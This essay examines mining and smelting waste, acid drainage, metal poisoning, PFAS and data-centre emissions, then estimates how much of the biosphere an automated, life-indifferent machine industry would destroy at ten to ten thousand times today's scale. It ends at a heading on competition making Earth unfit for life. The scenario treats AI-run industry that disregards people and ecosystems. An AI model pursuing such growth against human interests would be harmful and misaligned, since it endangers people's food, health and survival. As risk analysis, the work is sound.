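The Earth's crust is 0.0068 per cent copper on average, according to the International Copper Association (2023), and miners dig where natural processes have concentrated it to about eighty times that level. AME, a mining consultancy, calculates that the average copper content of ore fell from 0.75 per cent in 2005 to 0.56 per cent in 2023, and expects it to hold steady for the next five years. S&P Global (2025) puts the 2024 average at 0.55 per cent.

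At that grade, 182 tonnes of ore contain one tonne of copper. Processing plants typically recover a little under 90 per cent of it, so a tonne of metal takes about 210 tonnes of ore. Miners also remove rock with too little copper to be worth processing. Our World in Data's *Rock-to-metal ratios of mined materials* puts the total at 513 tonnes of rock per tonne of copper, so about 300 tonnes of that is waste rock. The totals for iron and aluminium are 9 and 7 tonnes. The method comes from *Rock-to-metal ratio* by Nassar, Lederer and colleagues (2022), which used data from more than 1,900 mining operations, according to the USGS (the US Geological Survey). Single mines can differ greatly from the average. The one in GRID-Arendal's *An average day in a large-sized copper mine* moves 154 tonnes of material per tonne of copper.

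A mill grinds the ore to fine sand and mixes it with water and chemicals that make the copper minerals stick to air bubbles. The froth yields about four tonnes of concentrate, a quarter of it copper. The other 205 tonnes or so are tailings, the ground rock and process water left after extraction, which run as slurry into a pond behind a dam. Grinding alone uses about 4,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The whole route from mine to pure metal takes very roughly 30 to 60 billion joules, about the energy in a tonne of oil. It also uses roughly 100 to 250 cubic metres of water, depending on the ore and how much water the mill recycles.

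About 90 per cent of the world's copper comes from sulphide ores, according to the Kupferinstitut, the German copper institute. Chalcopyrite, the commonest copper mineral, contains slightly more sulphur than copper. A smelter melts the concentrate with sand and blows in air or oxygen:

2CuFeS₂ + 5O₂ + SiO₂ → 2Cu + Fe₂SiO₄ + 4SO₂

The burning sulphur provides most of the furnace's heat. For each tonne of copper produced, the iron ends up in about two tonnes of slag, a glassy rock, and the sulphur forms at least two tonnes of sulphur dioxide. The smelter can vent this gas or turn it into about three tonnes of sulphuric acid.

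### How much waste the world's mines produce

The forecasting firm BMI expected mines to produce 23.8 million tonnes of copper in 2025, according to SMM's *Global copper mine production expected to grow by an average of 2.9%* (2025). At 513 tonnes of rock per tonne of metal, that means moving about 12 billion tonnes. Nassar and colleagues calculate 37.6 billion tonnes of rock for the 25 commodities they studied, or more than four tonnes per person, and attribute 83 per cent of it to iron ore, copper and gold. The Austrian Federal Ministry of Finance's *World Mining Data 2026* (2026), which also counts fuels, reports that mining output rose from 11.3 billion tonnes in 2000 to 19.4 billion in 2024, a pace that doubles output about every 31 years.

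Estimates of tailings vary more, because nobody weighs them all. The UN's disaster-risk office, UNDRR, gives a range of 8.85 to 14.4 billion tonnes a year. Global Tailings Review's *Lessons from Tailings Facility Data Disclosures* (2020) derives the top figure by taking the volumes that reporting companies planned to produce and scaling them up to world mineral production. S&P Global (2026) calculates only 131 billion tonnes for 1991 to 2025, an average of 3.7 billion a year. Its data cover only the mines it tracks, and in the early years mines produced less metal and used richer ore.

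Copper production allows a rough check of UNDRR's range. About four-fifths of copper passes through mills that leave tailings, so at 205 tonnes of tailings per tonne of copper, the world's copper mines would produce about 3.9 billion tonnes of tailings a year. According to *Global tailings storage facilities*, copper accounts for about 41 per cent of the recorded volume in storage. If its share of each year's tailings is similar, all mines together produce about 9.5 billion tonnes a year, near the bottom of UNDRR's range. Maest (2025) cites an estimate of 282.5 billion tonnes in storage in 2020.

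Satellite surveys have mapped roughly 100,000 square kilometres of mines and their waste heaps, less than 0.1 per cent of the world's land. Arndt and Philibert (2025) argue that mining accounts for a relatively small share of land use, water consumption and biodiversity loss. They are right about the area that mines occupy, but water and wind carry chemicals from the waste much farther.

### How mine waste turns water to acid

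Many ores contain pyrite, an iron sulphide with no copper in it, which mills usually discard with the tailings. Pyrite is stable deep underground, where little oxygen reaches it. Once a mine has crushed it and piled it in the open, it reacts with air and rain:

2FeS₂ + 7O₂ + 2H₂O → 2Fe²⁺ + 4SO₄²⁻ + 4H⁺

The hydrogen ions make the water acid. Oxygen then converts the dissolved iron into a more reactive form:

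4Fe²⁺ + O₂ + 4H⁺ → 4Fe³⁺ + 2H₂O

In acid water this second reaction would take years on its own, but some bacteria live on the energy it releases and speed it up as much as a million times. The reactive iron attacks more pyrite without needing oxygen:

FeS₂ + 14Fe³⁺ + 8H₂O → 15Fe²⁺ + 2SO₄²⁻ + 16H⁺

This returns the iron to its first form, which the bacteria can oxidise again, and the cycle can continue for centuries until the pyrite runs out. The acid also dissolves copper, zinc, cadmium and other metals from the surrounding rock. Where cleaner water dilutes the drainage downstream, the iron settles as an orange sludge that smothers the stream bed.

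If the 205 tonnes of tailings from a tonne of copper contain 2 per cent pyrite, they can eventually produce nearly seven tonnes of sulphuric acid, which takes about the same weight of limestone to neutralise. Some ores contain enough carbonate rock to neutralise their own acid, so Adrianto (2022) used both ore composition and local hydrology to estimate how much metal leaches from tailings at 431 copper mines. Operators can also limit the acid by keeping tailings under water, because oxygen moves through still water about 10,000 times more slowly than through air.

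### How the metals poison organisms

Arsenic, cadmium, lead and mercury are poisonous mainly because they resemble elements that cells need or because they bind to proteins. Arsenate, a common form of arsenic, is so similar to phosphate that cells build it into the molecules that should store their energy, which then fall apart. Arsenite, another form, binds to sulphur atoms in enzymes and disables them. Cadmium enters plant roots through channels that normally carry metals such as zinc and iron. It builds up over decades in the kidneys of people who eat the crops, and damaged kidneys let calcium leak out of the body until the bones weaken. In the twentieth century, people in Toyama, Japan, who ate rice watered from a river below a zinc mine suffered so many painful fractures that the illness became known as *itai-itai*, or "it hurts, it hurts".

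Lead and mercury harm people and other animals in ways that they cannot harm machines. In nerve cells, lead takes the place of the calcium that triggers the release of chemical signals. It also replaces zinc in an enzyme that helps make blood. Children absorb more lead than adults, and it harms their developing brains at doses that cause no obvious illness. Bacteria in airless mud convert mercury into methylmercury, which passes easily into the brain. Animals excrete methylmercury slowly, so its concentration in large fish can be a million times that in the surrounding water.

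### Surveys of farmland and rivers

In *Global soil pollution by toxic metals threatens agriculture and human health* (*Science*, 2025), Hou, Jia and colleagues mapped seven toxic metals in the world's soils. They gathered measurements at 796,084 places from 1,493 regional studies, leaving out studies of known contaminated sites because those would have exaggerated the results. They divided the world into squares 10 kilometres across. A machine-learning model then used climate, geology, soil texture, terrain and economic data to predict where each metal exceeded countries' limits for farmland.

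The model estimates that 14 to 17 per cent of cropland, about 2.4 million square kilometres, exceeds the limit for at least one metal. Cadmium exceeds its limit on 9 per cent of cropland, nickel on 5.8 per cent, chromium on 3.2 per cent and arsenic on 1.1 per cent. The survey did not cover mercury. Between 0.9 and 1.4 billion people live where metals probably exceed a separate set of limits for human health and ecosystems.

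Some of this metal is there naturally, because weathering in hot, wet climates releases metals from rock and plants draw them up to the surface. Hou and colleagues found that measures of mining, such as a country's trade in ores, were the best economic predictors of pollution, but these measures are too coarse to trace the metal in a particular field to a particular mine. Soil above the limit still supports life, including crops, and the metals can reach people who eat them.

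*Impacts of metal mining on river systems* (Macklin, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) covers only pollution from mines. The researchers compiled the locations of 22,609 active and 159,735 abandoned metal mines and modelled how far rivers would carry the waste. More than 90 per cent of the metal travels attached to sediment. In their model, copper stays above the clean-up threshold for about 10 kilometres downstream and arsenic for about 46. They checked the results against measurements in 15 European river basins.

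Mining has contaminated an estimated 480,000 kilometres of river channels and 164,000 square kilometres of floodplains, where 23.5 million people live. Abandoned mines account for two-thirds of the floodplain area, because floodplains can hold the metals for 100 to 10,000 years. Tailings dam failures have affected far fewer people, about 320,000, but they can kill suddenly. The 2019 collapse at Brumadinho in Brazil killed 272 people, according to UNDRR.

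The true area is probably larger, because records from China, India and Russia are incomplete. But 164,000 square kilometres is only about 0.1 per cent of the world's land, and people still live on it. At today's scale, mining waste seriously endangers health and devastates rivers locally, but it does not threaten the biosphere as a whole.

### Smelters that outlived their forests

Nickel and copper smelters in Sudbury, Canada, and Norilsk, Russia, kept running for decades while the surrounding forest died. The two cities are natural experiments on whether heavy industry needs the living things around it.

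The first operators at Sudbury burned ore in open yards, heaped on beds of wood. *LANDSAT Satellite Monitoring of Forest Recovery* (Woodman, Meadows and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 of these yards released about 10 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide between 1888 and 1929. Smelters then replaced the yards and spread the damage more widely. Before 1972 they emitted 1.5 to 2.7 million tonnes of the gas a year, along with more than 1,000 tonnes of nickel and copper, according to Beckett (2021).

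Sulphur dioxide enters leaves through their pores and forms acid inside them. In the soil, acid frees aluminium, which stunts roots, and at Sudbury copper and nickel poisoned them as well. After the trees died, rain washed the soil off the hills. By 1970 about 170 square kilometres were almost bare, and another 720 held mostly stunted birch. Woodman and colleagues report soil with a pH as low as 2.2, about as acidic as lemon juice, up to seven kilometres from one smelter. The fumes also acidified more than 7,000 lakes. Wood cutting also helped strip the hills, as loggers had already taken many of the large pines and the roasting yards burned 3.3 million cubic metres of local wood.

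The damage at Norilsk covers a much larger area. Kirdyanov, Krusic and colleagues (2020), in *Ecological and conceptual consequences of Arctic pollution*, sampled hundreds of living and dead trees along a line through the polluted area. They worked out the year each dead tree had died by matching its rings to those of healthy forests far away. At their site 28 kilometres west of the city, about half the trees were dead, and at the next five sites all of them were. Even 85 kilometres to the southeast, only a quarter of the larches had survived, though most of the spruces had. They estimate that pollution has destroyed 24,000 square kilometres of forest since the 1960s, a little more than the area of Wales. In 2018 the complex released about 1.8 million tonnes of pollutants, 98 per cent of it sulphur dioxide.

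In *Condition of forest ecosystems*, Ziganshin, Voronin and Karbainov also identify sulphur dioxide as the main cause, and report finding no young larches in the polluted area to replace the dead ones. Norilsk's peak emissions were of the same order as Sudbury's, but its damaged area is about 27 times as large. Trees near their northern limit grow slowly and recover poorly, and Norilsk's emissions went on for longer. The two surveys also define damage differently, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

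The main difficulty in applying either case to an industry of machines is that both smelting cities depended on people. The smelters could do without the local forest only because workers, food and fuel came from places with living ecosystems. More than 100,000 people live in Norilsk, and ships bring most of the city's supplies because no road or railway connects it to the rest of Russia. Sudbury depended on railways, clean water and thousands of workers, and its roasting yards had used up the local wood supply by 1929. The two cities are good evidence that a smelter can keep running in a dead landscape. They don't show that industry could keep running on a dead planet, where machines would have to replace the workers and their food supply.

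### What brought Sudbury back

Farmers, residents, tourist lodges and a miners' union complained about Sudbury's fumes for decades, but the Ontario government exempted ore smelters from its 1958 air pollution law. In 1972 one smelter closed, and Inco, the largest operator, opened a 381-metre chimney at another. Sulphur dioxide in the city fell by at least half, mostly because the chimney spread the gas over a wider area. At Happy Valley, a village near a smelter owned by Inco's rival Falconbridge, most residents had instead accepted compensation and left by 1974, under the direction of the provincial government (Miller, 2020, *Who Killed Happy Valley?*).

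Stronger limits came only after acid rain began to damage lakes where wealthier people spent their summers. *Property, Technology, and Environmental Policy* (Temby and O'Connor, 2015) describes pressure from cottage owners, newspapers and a national coalition against acid rain. The United States was also unwilling to cut its emissions unless Canada acted. In 1985 Ontario ordered Inco to cut its emissions to 265,000 tonnes a year by 1994. By 2022 emissions from the Sudbury smelters had fallen by more than 98 per cent.

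Cleaner air alone did little for the worst land. Between 1970 and 1989, conifers returned to about a fifth of the stunted birch woods, but the bare areas hardly changed. Recovery there required about 10 tonnes of crushed limestone per hectare to make the soil less acidic, followed by fertiliser, grass seed and trees. The city and the mining company Vale, which now owns Inco's operations, have limed about 7,900 hectares, a little under half of the once-bare area. Volunteers and paid crews have planted more than 10 million trees.

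Woodman and colleagues used 42 years of satellite images to compare four recovering areas with an undamaged forest 50 kilometres away. The recovering areas are now 89 per cent as green as the forest on average, but their soil and plants still hold 58 per cent less water on the hills and 34 per cent less on low ground. The City of Greater Sudbury's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) records more than 150,000 new seedlings and five more hectares limed that year.

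### Lasting chemicals from chip factories

Chip factories use PFAS, a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals with strong bonds between carbon and fluorine. PFAS are in the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits, in some cleaning and etching liquids, and in pipes that must withstand acid. Like the fluorinated greenhouse gases from the same factories, they hardly break down in nature. But many PFAS dissolve in water, so they end up in rivers, crops and animals.

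Some PFAS bind to proteins in the blood and stay in the body for years. Studies of exposed people link the two best known, PFOA and PFOS, to higher cholesterol, weaker responses to vaccines and, for PFOA, kidney cancer. The US limit for each in drinking water is 4 parts per trillion. The world's freshwater lakes and rivers hold about 93,000 cubic kilometres, so roughly 370 tonnes of PFOA, evenly mixed, would bring all of them to that limit:

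9.3 × 10¹⁶ kg × 4 × 10⁻¹² ≈ 3.7 × 10⁵ kg

In reality the chemical would not mix evenly, and rivers would gradually carry much of it to the sea. The limit is set to prevent illness over a lifetime, so water slightly above it would not kill anyone quickly. Chip makers have largely replaced PFOA and PFOS with PFAS that have shorter carbon chains. These usually leave the body sooner but are harder to filter out of water. Chip factories are a smaller source than firefighting foam or the plants that make fluorinated plastics. PFAS are therefore a better example of damage that accumulates unnoticed than of something that could sterilise a region.

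Factories can capture PFAS on carbon or resin and destroy them by heating them above about 1,000 °C. An industry with no concern for life would have little reason to do so, because PFAS do not corrode metal and chip factories have to purify their water anyway.

### Exhaust from data centres

AI companies have built data centres faster than power companies can connect them to the grid, so some run their own gas turbines. The heat inside a turbine makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides. These irritate the lungs, and in sunlight they help form ozone, which damages lungs and leaves.

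A turbine with low-emission burners typically releases about 0.4 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, so a data centre drawing one gigawatt from such turbines all year would emit about 3,500 tonnes. Norilsk released about 500 times that mass of sulphur dioxide in 2018. The data centre's exhaust would mainly affect people living nearby. Adding ammonia to the exhaust over a catalyst can cut nitrogen oxide emissions by about 90 per cent by converting the oxides back to nitrogen.

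Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, before it had an air permit. Residents protested, but the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025. Most data centres also keep diesel generators for power cuts. These run for few hours a year but emit soot and much more nitrogen oxide per unit of electricity than gas turbines do.

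Servers need about as much protection from this exhaust as people do. HP's limit for nitrogen oxides is 50 parts per billion, and the US health standard for nitrogen dioxide is an annual average of 53 parts per billion. The operator can filter the air that enters the servers but not the air that the neighbours breathe.

### What machines would recover and what they would leave

An indifferent operator captures a pollutant when capture costs less than the value of the captured material plus the damage it would otherwise do to the operator's own equipment.

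| Residue | Harm to machines | Value as raw material |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | Rusts steel and corrodes electronics | High if something nearby needs acid |
| Copper and nickel dust | Slight | High, since it is the product |
| Acid mine drainage | Attacks pumps, pipes and concrete | Low, except where it carries much copper |
| Arsenic, cadmium and mercury | Almost none at the levels in soil and rivers | Low beyond small markets |
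| PFAS | None known | Almost none once diluted |
| Nitrogen oxides | Corrode electronics; the ozone they form cracks rubber | Almost none |

Sulphur dioxide is the most hopeful case. For years Inco argued that its furnace gases were too dilute to turn into acid cheaply and that it could not sell the acid anyway. It met the 1985 limit by installing furnaces that used nearly pure oxygen, which concentrated the gas and saved fuel and labour. The project cost about 500 million Canadian dollars and was saving an estimated 70 million a year by 1994. One Inco executive said that only the pollution rules justified the new smelter, while a former executive said the company would have wanted it for business reasons. If the former executive was right, an efficient machine industry would have made much the same change even without the rules.

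It might still vent the last few per cent of the sulphur. The Government of Canada (1990) reported that smelters built since 1980 kept more than 90 per cent of the ore's sulphur out of the air. If every copper smelter in the world let 10 per cent escape, they would release about 4 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, more than twice what Norilsk released in 2018. The acid made from captured sulphur also sells for little and is heavy and dangerous to ship, so a remote smelter like Norilsk's has little reason to make it.

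Old tailings are worth reworking for their metal. By the figures for one tonne of copper, they still contain about 0.07 per cent copper, ten times the average in the crust, and the original mine has already paid to grind them. Minera Valle Central in Chile extracts copper from old tailings with some of the lowest carbon emissions in the industry, according to a 2025 analysis by S&P Global. Gaynor, Karl and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the hypothetical endowment of critical minerals and other commodities*, expect reprocessing to reduce environmental risks as well as supply metals. Adrianto (2023), in *Toward sustainable reprocessing and valorization of sulfidic Cu tailings*, finds that some methods could reduce several kinds of environmental harm in the European Union.

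But removing the copper leaves more than 99.9 per cent of the tailings behind. The risk of acid falls only if the operator also removes or covers the pyrite. Machines could get sulphur and iron from pyrite, but smelters already produce sulphur, and iron ore contains more iron. An industry that recovered everything of value to it would therefore still leave most of the rock, much of the pyrite and nearly all the arsenic.

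## How much of the biosphere would be lost at each scale of industry

An industry ten times the size of today's could cause a mass extinction if it burned coal, oil and gas, but most ecosystems might survive if it used clean power. At a thousand times today's size, waste heat would kill nearly all plants and animals on land, even with clean power. Size here means energy use, with mining, building and emissions growing in step. These estimates are rough and could be wrong by a factor of several.

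### What people have done so far

Earth scientists measure the present damage against nine planetary boundaries, which are limits on global processes such as climate change and forest loss. If all nine limits are kept, they expect the planet to stay roughly as it has been for the past 11,700 years. People have crossed seven, each further than ever before, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026). Only the ozone layer and airborne particles remain within their limits. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) lists four in the high-risk zone: climate change, damage to the living world, the flow of nitrogen and phosphorus from fertiliser, and synthetic chemicals.

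The institute's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) gives the underlying measurements and the activities behind them.

| Measure | Boundary | Value in 2025 | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air | 350 ppm | 423 ppm | Fossil fuels |
| Extinctions per million species each year | 10 | 100 to 1,000 | Farming, logging, fishing |
| Plant growth that people appropriate | 10% | 30% | Farming, logging |
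| Forest left, as a share of the original | 75% | 59% | Cropland, grazing, logging |
| Mined phosphorus spread on fields each year | 6.2 million tonnes | 18.2 million tonnes | Fertiliser |
| Aragonite saturation of surface seawater | 2.86 | 2.84 | Fossil fuels |

Crossing a planetary boundary raises the risk of large changes, but life does not die out at that point. People have crossed seven boundaries while the human population and harvests reached record highs. Coral reefs are much closer to collapse. Between January 2023 and September 2025, about 84 per cent of the world's reef area experienced enough heat to bleach coral. Bleaching coral expels the algae that feed it, and it starves if the heat lasts.

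Farming causes most of the damage to forests and wildlife, and machines do not need food. By 2000, cropland covered 12 per cent of the world's ice-free land and pasture another 22 per cent, according to *The Human Impact on All Soil-Forming Factors during the Anthropocene*. If farming stopped and industry stayed at its present size, wild plants and animals would take over most of that land, as they have around the Chernobyl nuclear plant since people left in 1986. A machine industry of today's size could therefore be catastrophic for people but leave the rest of the biosphere better off.

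Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, estimate that buildings, roads and other objects in use began to outweigh all living things in 2020, give or take six years. Each weighed about 1.1 trillion tonnes, not counting the water in living things. Human-made mass, excluding tailings and waste rock, was doubling roughly every 20 years. People had halved the mass of plants since farming began, from about 2 trillion tonnes to 1 trillion.

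The area that human-made mass covers matters more than its weight, which is a poor guide to harm because nearly all of the mass came from rock and gravel. Spread evenly over all land, today's human-made mass would form a layer of concrete 3 millimetres thick, and a thousand times as much would form a layer 3 metres thick.

### The end-Permian extinction

The nearest natural comparison is the end-Permian extinction of about 252 million years ago, the worst in the fossil record. Volcanoes in Siberia erupted through coal and other carbon-rich rock, releasing between 4 trillion and several tens of trillions of tonnes of carbon. Carbon dioxide in the air rose from roughly 400 to 2,500 parts per million, and the planet warmed by about 10 °C. About 81 per cent of marine species and 70 per cent of land vertebrate species died out, most of them within roughly 60,000 years.

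Many ocean animals suffocated. Warm water holds less oxygen, and a warm surface layer floats on the cold water below instead of mixing oxygen down into it. Cold-blooded animals also need more oxygen as they warm. In climate models of the event, the ocean loses about three-quarters of its oxygen. Sulphate-using bacteria then spread, and their hydrogen sulphide poisons many of the animals that remain.

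Fossil fuels hold up to about 10,000 billion tonnes of carbon, so industry could release about as much as the volcanoes did, and far faster. If the volcanoes released 12,000 billion tonnes over 60,000 years, they averaged 0.2 billion tonnes a year, while people now release about 11 billion. An industry ten times larger that burned the same mix of fuels would release all 10,000 billion tonnes in about a century. At the current rate of 100 to 1,000 extinctions per million species each year, losing 81 per cent of species would take 1,700 to 17,000 years.

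Acidification is much worse when carbon dioxide is released quickly. Over thousands of years, chalky mud on the seabed dissolves and neutralises much of the acid that carbon dioxide forms in seawater, but within a century this process barely starts. Fast warming also leaves forests no time to spread towards the poles as their old ranges become too hot. The deep ocean loses oxygen more slowly, because it takes around a thousand years to mix with the surface. A burst of emissions lasting a few decades might end before the deep sea lost its oxygen, but this delay would not protect it if industry kept running.

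An expanding industry could also keep digging up or building over the places where survivors live, which the volcanoes didn't do. Life took millions of years to recover from the eruptions, starting from the species that survived. But the deep seabed holds much more chalk now than it did then, because the plankton that produce most of it had not yet evolved, so the modern ocean can eventually neutralize more acid.

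### Four levels of loss

Even the end-Permian extinction left plants, insects, fish and the ancestors of mammals alive. Ending complex life would take far more damage than a mass extinction, but some smaller losses would be disastrous for people.

Farming would collapse first because it needs large areas of flat, watered land and weather cool enough for crops to flower. The world stores enough grain for about four months, so if most harvests failed two years in a row, billions of people would starve.

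Human extinction is much harder to cause, because a small group could farm wherever the climate stayed cool or live in a sealed refuge. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. Indoor crops turn roughly 1 to 2 per cent of their lamps' electricity into food energy, so a refuge needs 5 to 10 kilowatts per person for food alone. A 100-megawatt reactor could feed at least 10,000 people. They would also need spare parts for decades, and the machines outside would have to leave them alone.

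Killing all complex life (animals, plants and fungi) would require heat or loss of oxygen to reach the bottom of the sea. Sterilisation would also require killing every microbe. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* gives a mass of about 200 billion tonnes for bacteria and similar cells, roughly a tenth of all living matter when its water is included. Many of these cells live in rock up to several kilometres down.

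### From ten to ten thousand times today's industry

These estimates describe an industry that stays at each size long enough for the climate to respond.

| | Today | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming from waste heat, with feedbacks | 0.03 °C | 0.3 °C | 3 °C | 30 °C or more, perhaps a runaway | Runaway |
| Main cause of loss | Farming, carbon dioxide | Carbon dioxide; with clean power, mining and land use | Land use, mining and heating together | Waste heat | Waste heat |
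| Crops | Record harvests | Fail in much of the tropics; with clean power, mostly survive | Most farmland lost | None outdoors, except perhaps near the poles | None |
| Forests | 59% of original area | Widespread death; with clean power, regional losses | Most lost or badly damaged | Nearly all dead | Dead |
| Ocean life | Reefs failing | Mass extinction; with clean power, reefs still at risk | Mass extinction | Surface animals die first, deep-sea animals over centuries | All animals die |
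| Vertebrates | Extinctions far above natural rate | Many species lost; with clean power, most survive | Most species lost | Mainly deep-sea fish left | None |
| Microbes | Little affected | Little affected | Little affected | Many survive | Survive only deep in rock |
| People | About 8 billion | Outdoors | Outdoors in small numbers | Refuges, perhaps outdoors near the poles | Refuges at best, for a limited time |

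If industry grew to ten times its present size, the loss would depend mostly on its energy source. Burning half of all fossil carbon would take about 50 years and warm the planet by 6 to 10 °C, close to the warming in the end-Permian extinction. It would also push aragonite saturation below 1 in nearly all surface water, where aragonite, the mineral in coral skeletons and many shells, would dissolve. If industry ran on solar power instead, panels would cover about 4 per cent of the world's land, less than the area of the Sahara. Mines and their waste heaps would cover about a million square kilometres, and contaminated floodplains would cover somewhat more. This would ruin many rivers, but most ecosystems would survive.

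People might build an industry of this size to supply their own consumption. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Human consumption is a less plausible reason for building larger industries.

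If industry grew to a hundred times its present size, land would become the main problem. Solar panels would need about 37 per cent of all land, more than crops and pasture use now. Nuclear reactors would need far less land, but their waste heat would warm the planet by about 3 °C. A century of leaking fluorinated gases could double that warming to about 6 °C, the level at which biodiversity might collapse. Mines would move enough rock each year to cover all land to a depth of one centimetre.

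At this scale, copper smelters that let a tenth of their sulphur escape would release 400 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. If the gas killed as much forest per tonne as Norilsk's emissions did, it would also destroy about 5 million square kilometres of forest, an eighth of the world's total. The real figure would probably be lower, because Norilsk's Arctic trees are especially vulnerable. The gas would form a haze that reflected sunlight and offset some of the warming. People could still live outdoors in the cooler regions, but with most farmland gone, there would be enough food for only a small fraction of today's population.

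Heat overtakes land use as the main cause of loss when industry is between a hundred and a thousand times its present size. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that 10 to 12 °C of warming would make large parts of Earth too hot for people and most other mammals. Waste heat from an industry 300 to 400 times the present size would be enough on its own to cause that much warming.

At a thousand times today's scale of industry, the planet would warm by 30 °C or more and might enter a runaway greenhouse. Tropical seas would pass 50 °C, which no fish can survive. Life in the deep sea would last longer, because 40 W/m² of heat spread through the whole ocean warms it by only about 0.1 °C a year. On land, the last places cool enough for people would be high ground near the poles. The interior of Antarctica now averages about −50 °C, so parts of it might stay bearable unless a runaway greenhouse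 began.

An industry ten thousand times today's size would release 400 W/m², far more than a planet with oceans can radiate away in addition to the sunlight it absorbs. Even if the heat spread through the whole ocean, the water would warm by about 1 °C a year. After a little more than a century it would pass the 122 °C limit for known microbes, and the pressure of its own steam would keep it liquid. Microbes deep in rock would survive much longer, because heat takes roughly 10,000 years to travel a kilometre or two down. A refuge in cool rock could also protect people for a while, but it would have nowhere to release its own heat once the rock around it warmed.

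As Earth heated up, ordinary chips would fail long before the last microbes died. Industry would therefore be unlikely to sterilise the planet by accident, unless its machines could work at several hundred degrees or runaway warming continued after the machines had stopped.

### How soon industry could grow that much

Energy use has grown by about 2 per cent a year, a rate that doubles it every 35 years. Some researchers expect much faster growth once AI and robots can do all the work of making more machines.

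| Size compared with today | Growth of 2% a year | Doubling every two years | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 116 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| 100 times | 233 years | 13 years | 7 years |
| 1,000 times | 349 years | 20 years | 10 years |
| 10,000 times | 465 years | 27 years | 13 years |

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes how industry could grow quickly in three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robot factories then build more robot factories, doubling about once a year with existing physical technology. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. Forethought bases that last estimate on how costs fall with experience and how quickly living things reproduce.

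The argument for yearly doubling depends on the fact that factories cannot currently make workers. A country that builds many more factories soon has nobody to run them, so it consumes most of its output instead of reinvesting it. In an economy with one product, the growth rate is

*g* = *s*/*v* − *d*

where *s* is the share of output reinvested, *v* is the value of factories and equipment needed to produce one dollar of output a year, and *d* is the share that wears out each year. For US industry without housing, *v* is very roughly 1.4 and *d* about 0.08. If machines reinvested everything, *g* would be 0.63 a year, and output would double in about 13 months. If they reinvested a fifth, the formula would give growth of about 6 per cent a year.

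Binder does this calculation in much more detail, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He also finds that a fully automated economy could double about once a year, or closer to every two years without fossil fuels. Growth would start slowly because few robots exist. Electricity output would take about four years to double and another two to double again. At these rates, industry would take 14 to 22 years to grow a thousandfold.

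One objection is that machines may never do every job. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short, and machines would probably learn the remaining tasks by then. Twentyfold growth is only a little more than four doublings, so an industry a hundred times larger would depend on machines learning those tasks. Another objection is that governments would forbid such growth. Binder answers that some country would allow it for the wealth and military power. This is plausible, but the same competition would give rival countries a strong reason to stop it.

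Binder also argues that minerals would not stop growth, because mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output. Even if metal cost ten times as much to extract, most of the economy's resources would remain available for growth. However, he does not account for poorer ores, and he assumes 2017 production methods. Those methods could improve greatly, but an economy a thousand times larger would also need space for its factories and waste. Binder notes that Wassily Leontief, who invented input-output tables, used them in 1945 to forecast US steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, but that success is weak evidence about an economy that grows a thousandfold.

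Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* gives an average doubling time of about three years for production across all kinds of robot. Output of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months, but from a base of only about 16,000 in 2025. A shortage of precision reducers, the gears that let motors move joints accurately, currently limits production to about 500,000 a year, though Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise that limit. Yearly doubling of the whole economy therefore seems possible with full automation, but far from certain.

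Very fast growth would also delay the evidence of harm. If industry doubled every year, all the waste heat it had ever released would equal about 1.4 years of its current output. By the time it reached a thousand times today's size, it would have released enough heat to warm the top 100 metres of the sea by about 4 °C. A year later the warming would reach 9 °C, and a year after that, 18 °C. People watching only the temperature would have at most a few years between clear warning signs and lethal heat.

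Ice responds much more slowly. Globaia's *Planetary Boundaries* (2026) describes research published in November 2026 which found that at least 640 trillion tonnes of land ice will melt even if industry causes no further warming. That would raise the sea level by about 1.7 metres.

### What cleaner technology changes

Better technology can greatly reduce pollution per unit of output, as it did at Sudbury's smelters. A 98 per cent cut like that one lets industry grow fiftyfold before total pollution returns to its old level. At 2 per cent growth a year that takes nearly 200 years, but if industry doubles every year it takes less than six.

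Cement kilns would emit carbon dioxide even if they ran on clean power, because the limestone they heat gives off the gas. The limestone now releases about 1.6 billion tonnes a year, in addition to emissions from the kilns' fuel. At a hundred times today's production, it would release about four times as much carbon dioxide as all fossil fuels do now. Operators could capture most of it or use a different building material.

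Waste heat is much harder to reduce. Turning iron ore into iron takes at least 7 billion joules a tonne, and good steelworks use about 20 billion, so even a perfect process would save only about two-thirds. Computing has much more room to improve, because chips use many thousands of times the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit. But if demand for computing kept growing, the energy saved could be used to run more chips. Balbi and Lingam find that cutting waste heat tenfold changes their timescales only modestly. A tenfold cut would delay any given level of warming by 116 years if industry grew 2 per cent a year, or by a little over three years if it doubled every year.

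Industry can save land by building upwards, underground or in deserts, but it still needs either solar power, which takes up ground, or nuclear power, which adds more heat. Panels over the Sahara could supply nearly 20 times the energy people use today, and panels over all the world's hot deserts perhaps 50 times. Covering the deserts would destroy their ecosystems but leave forests and farmland free of panels. Once industry needed more power than panels on all the land could supply, it would have to use the oceans, add more heat to the planet or move into space.

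## Arguments that competition or selection would make Earth unfit for life

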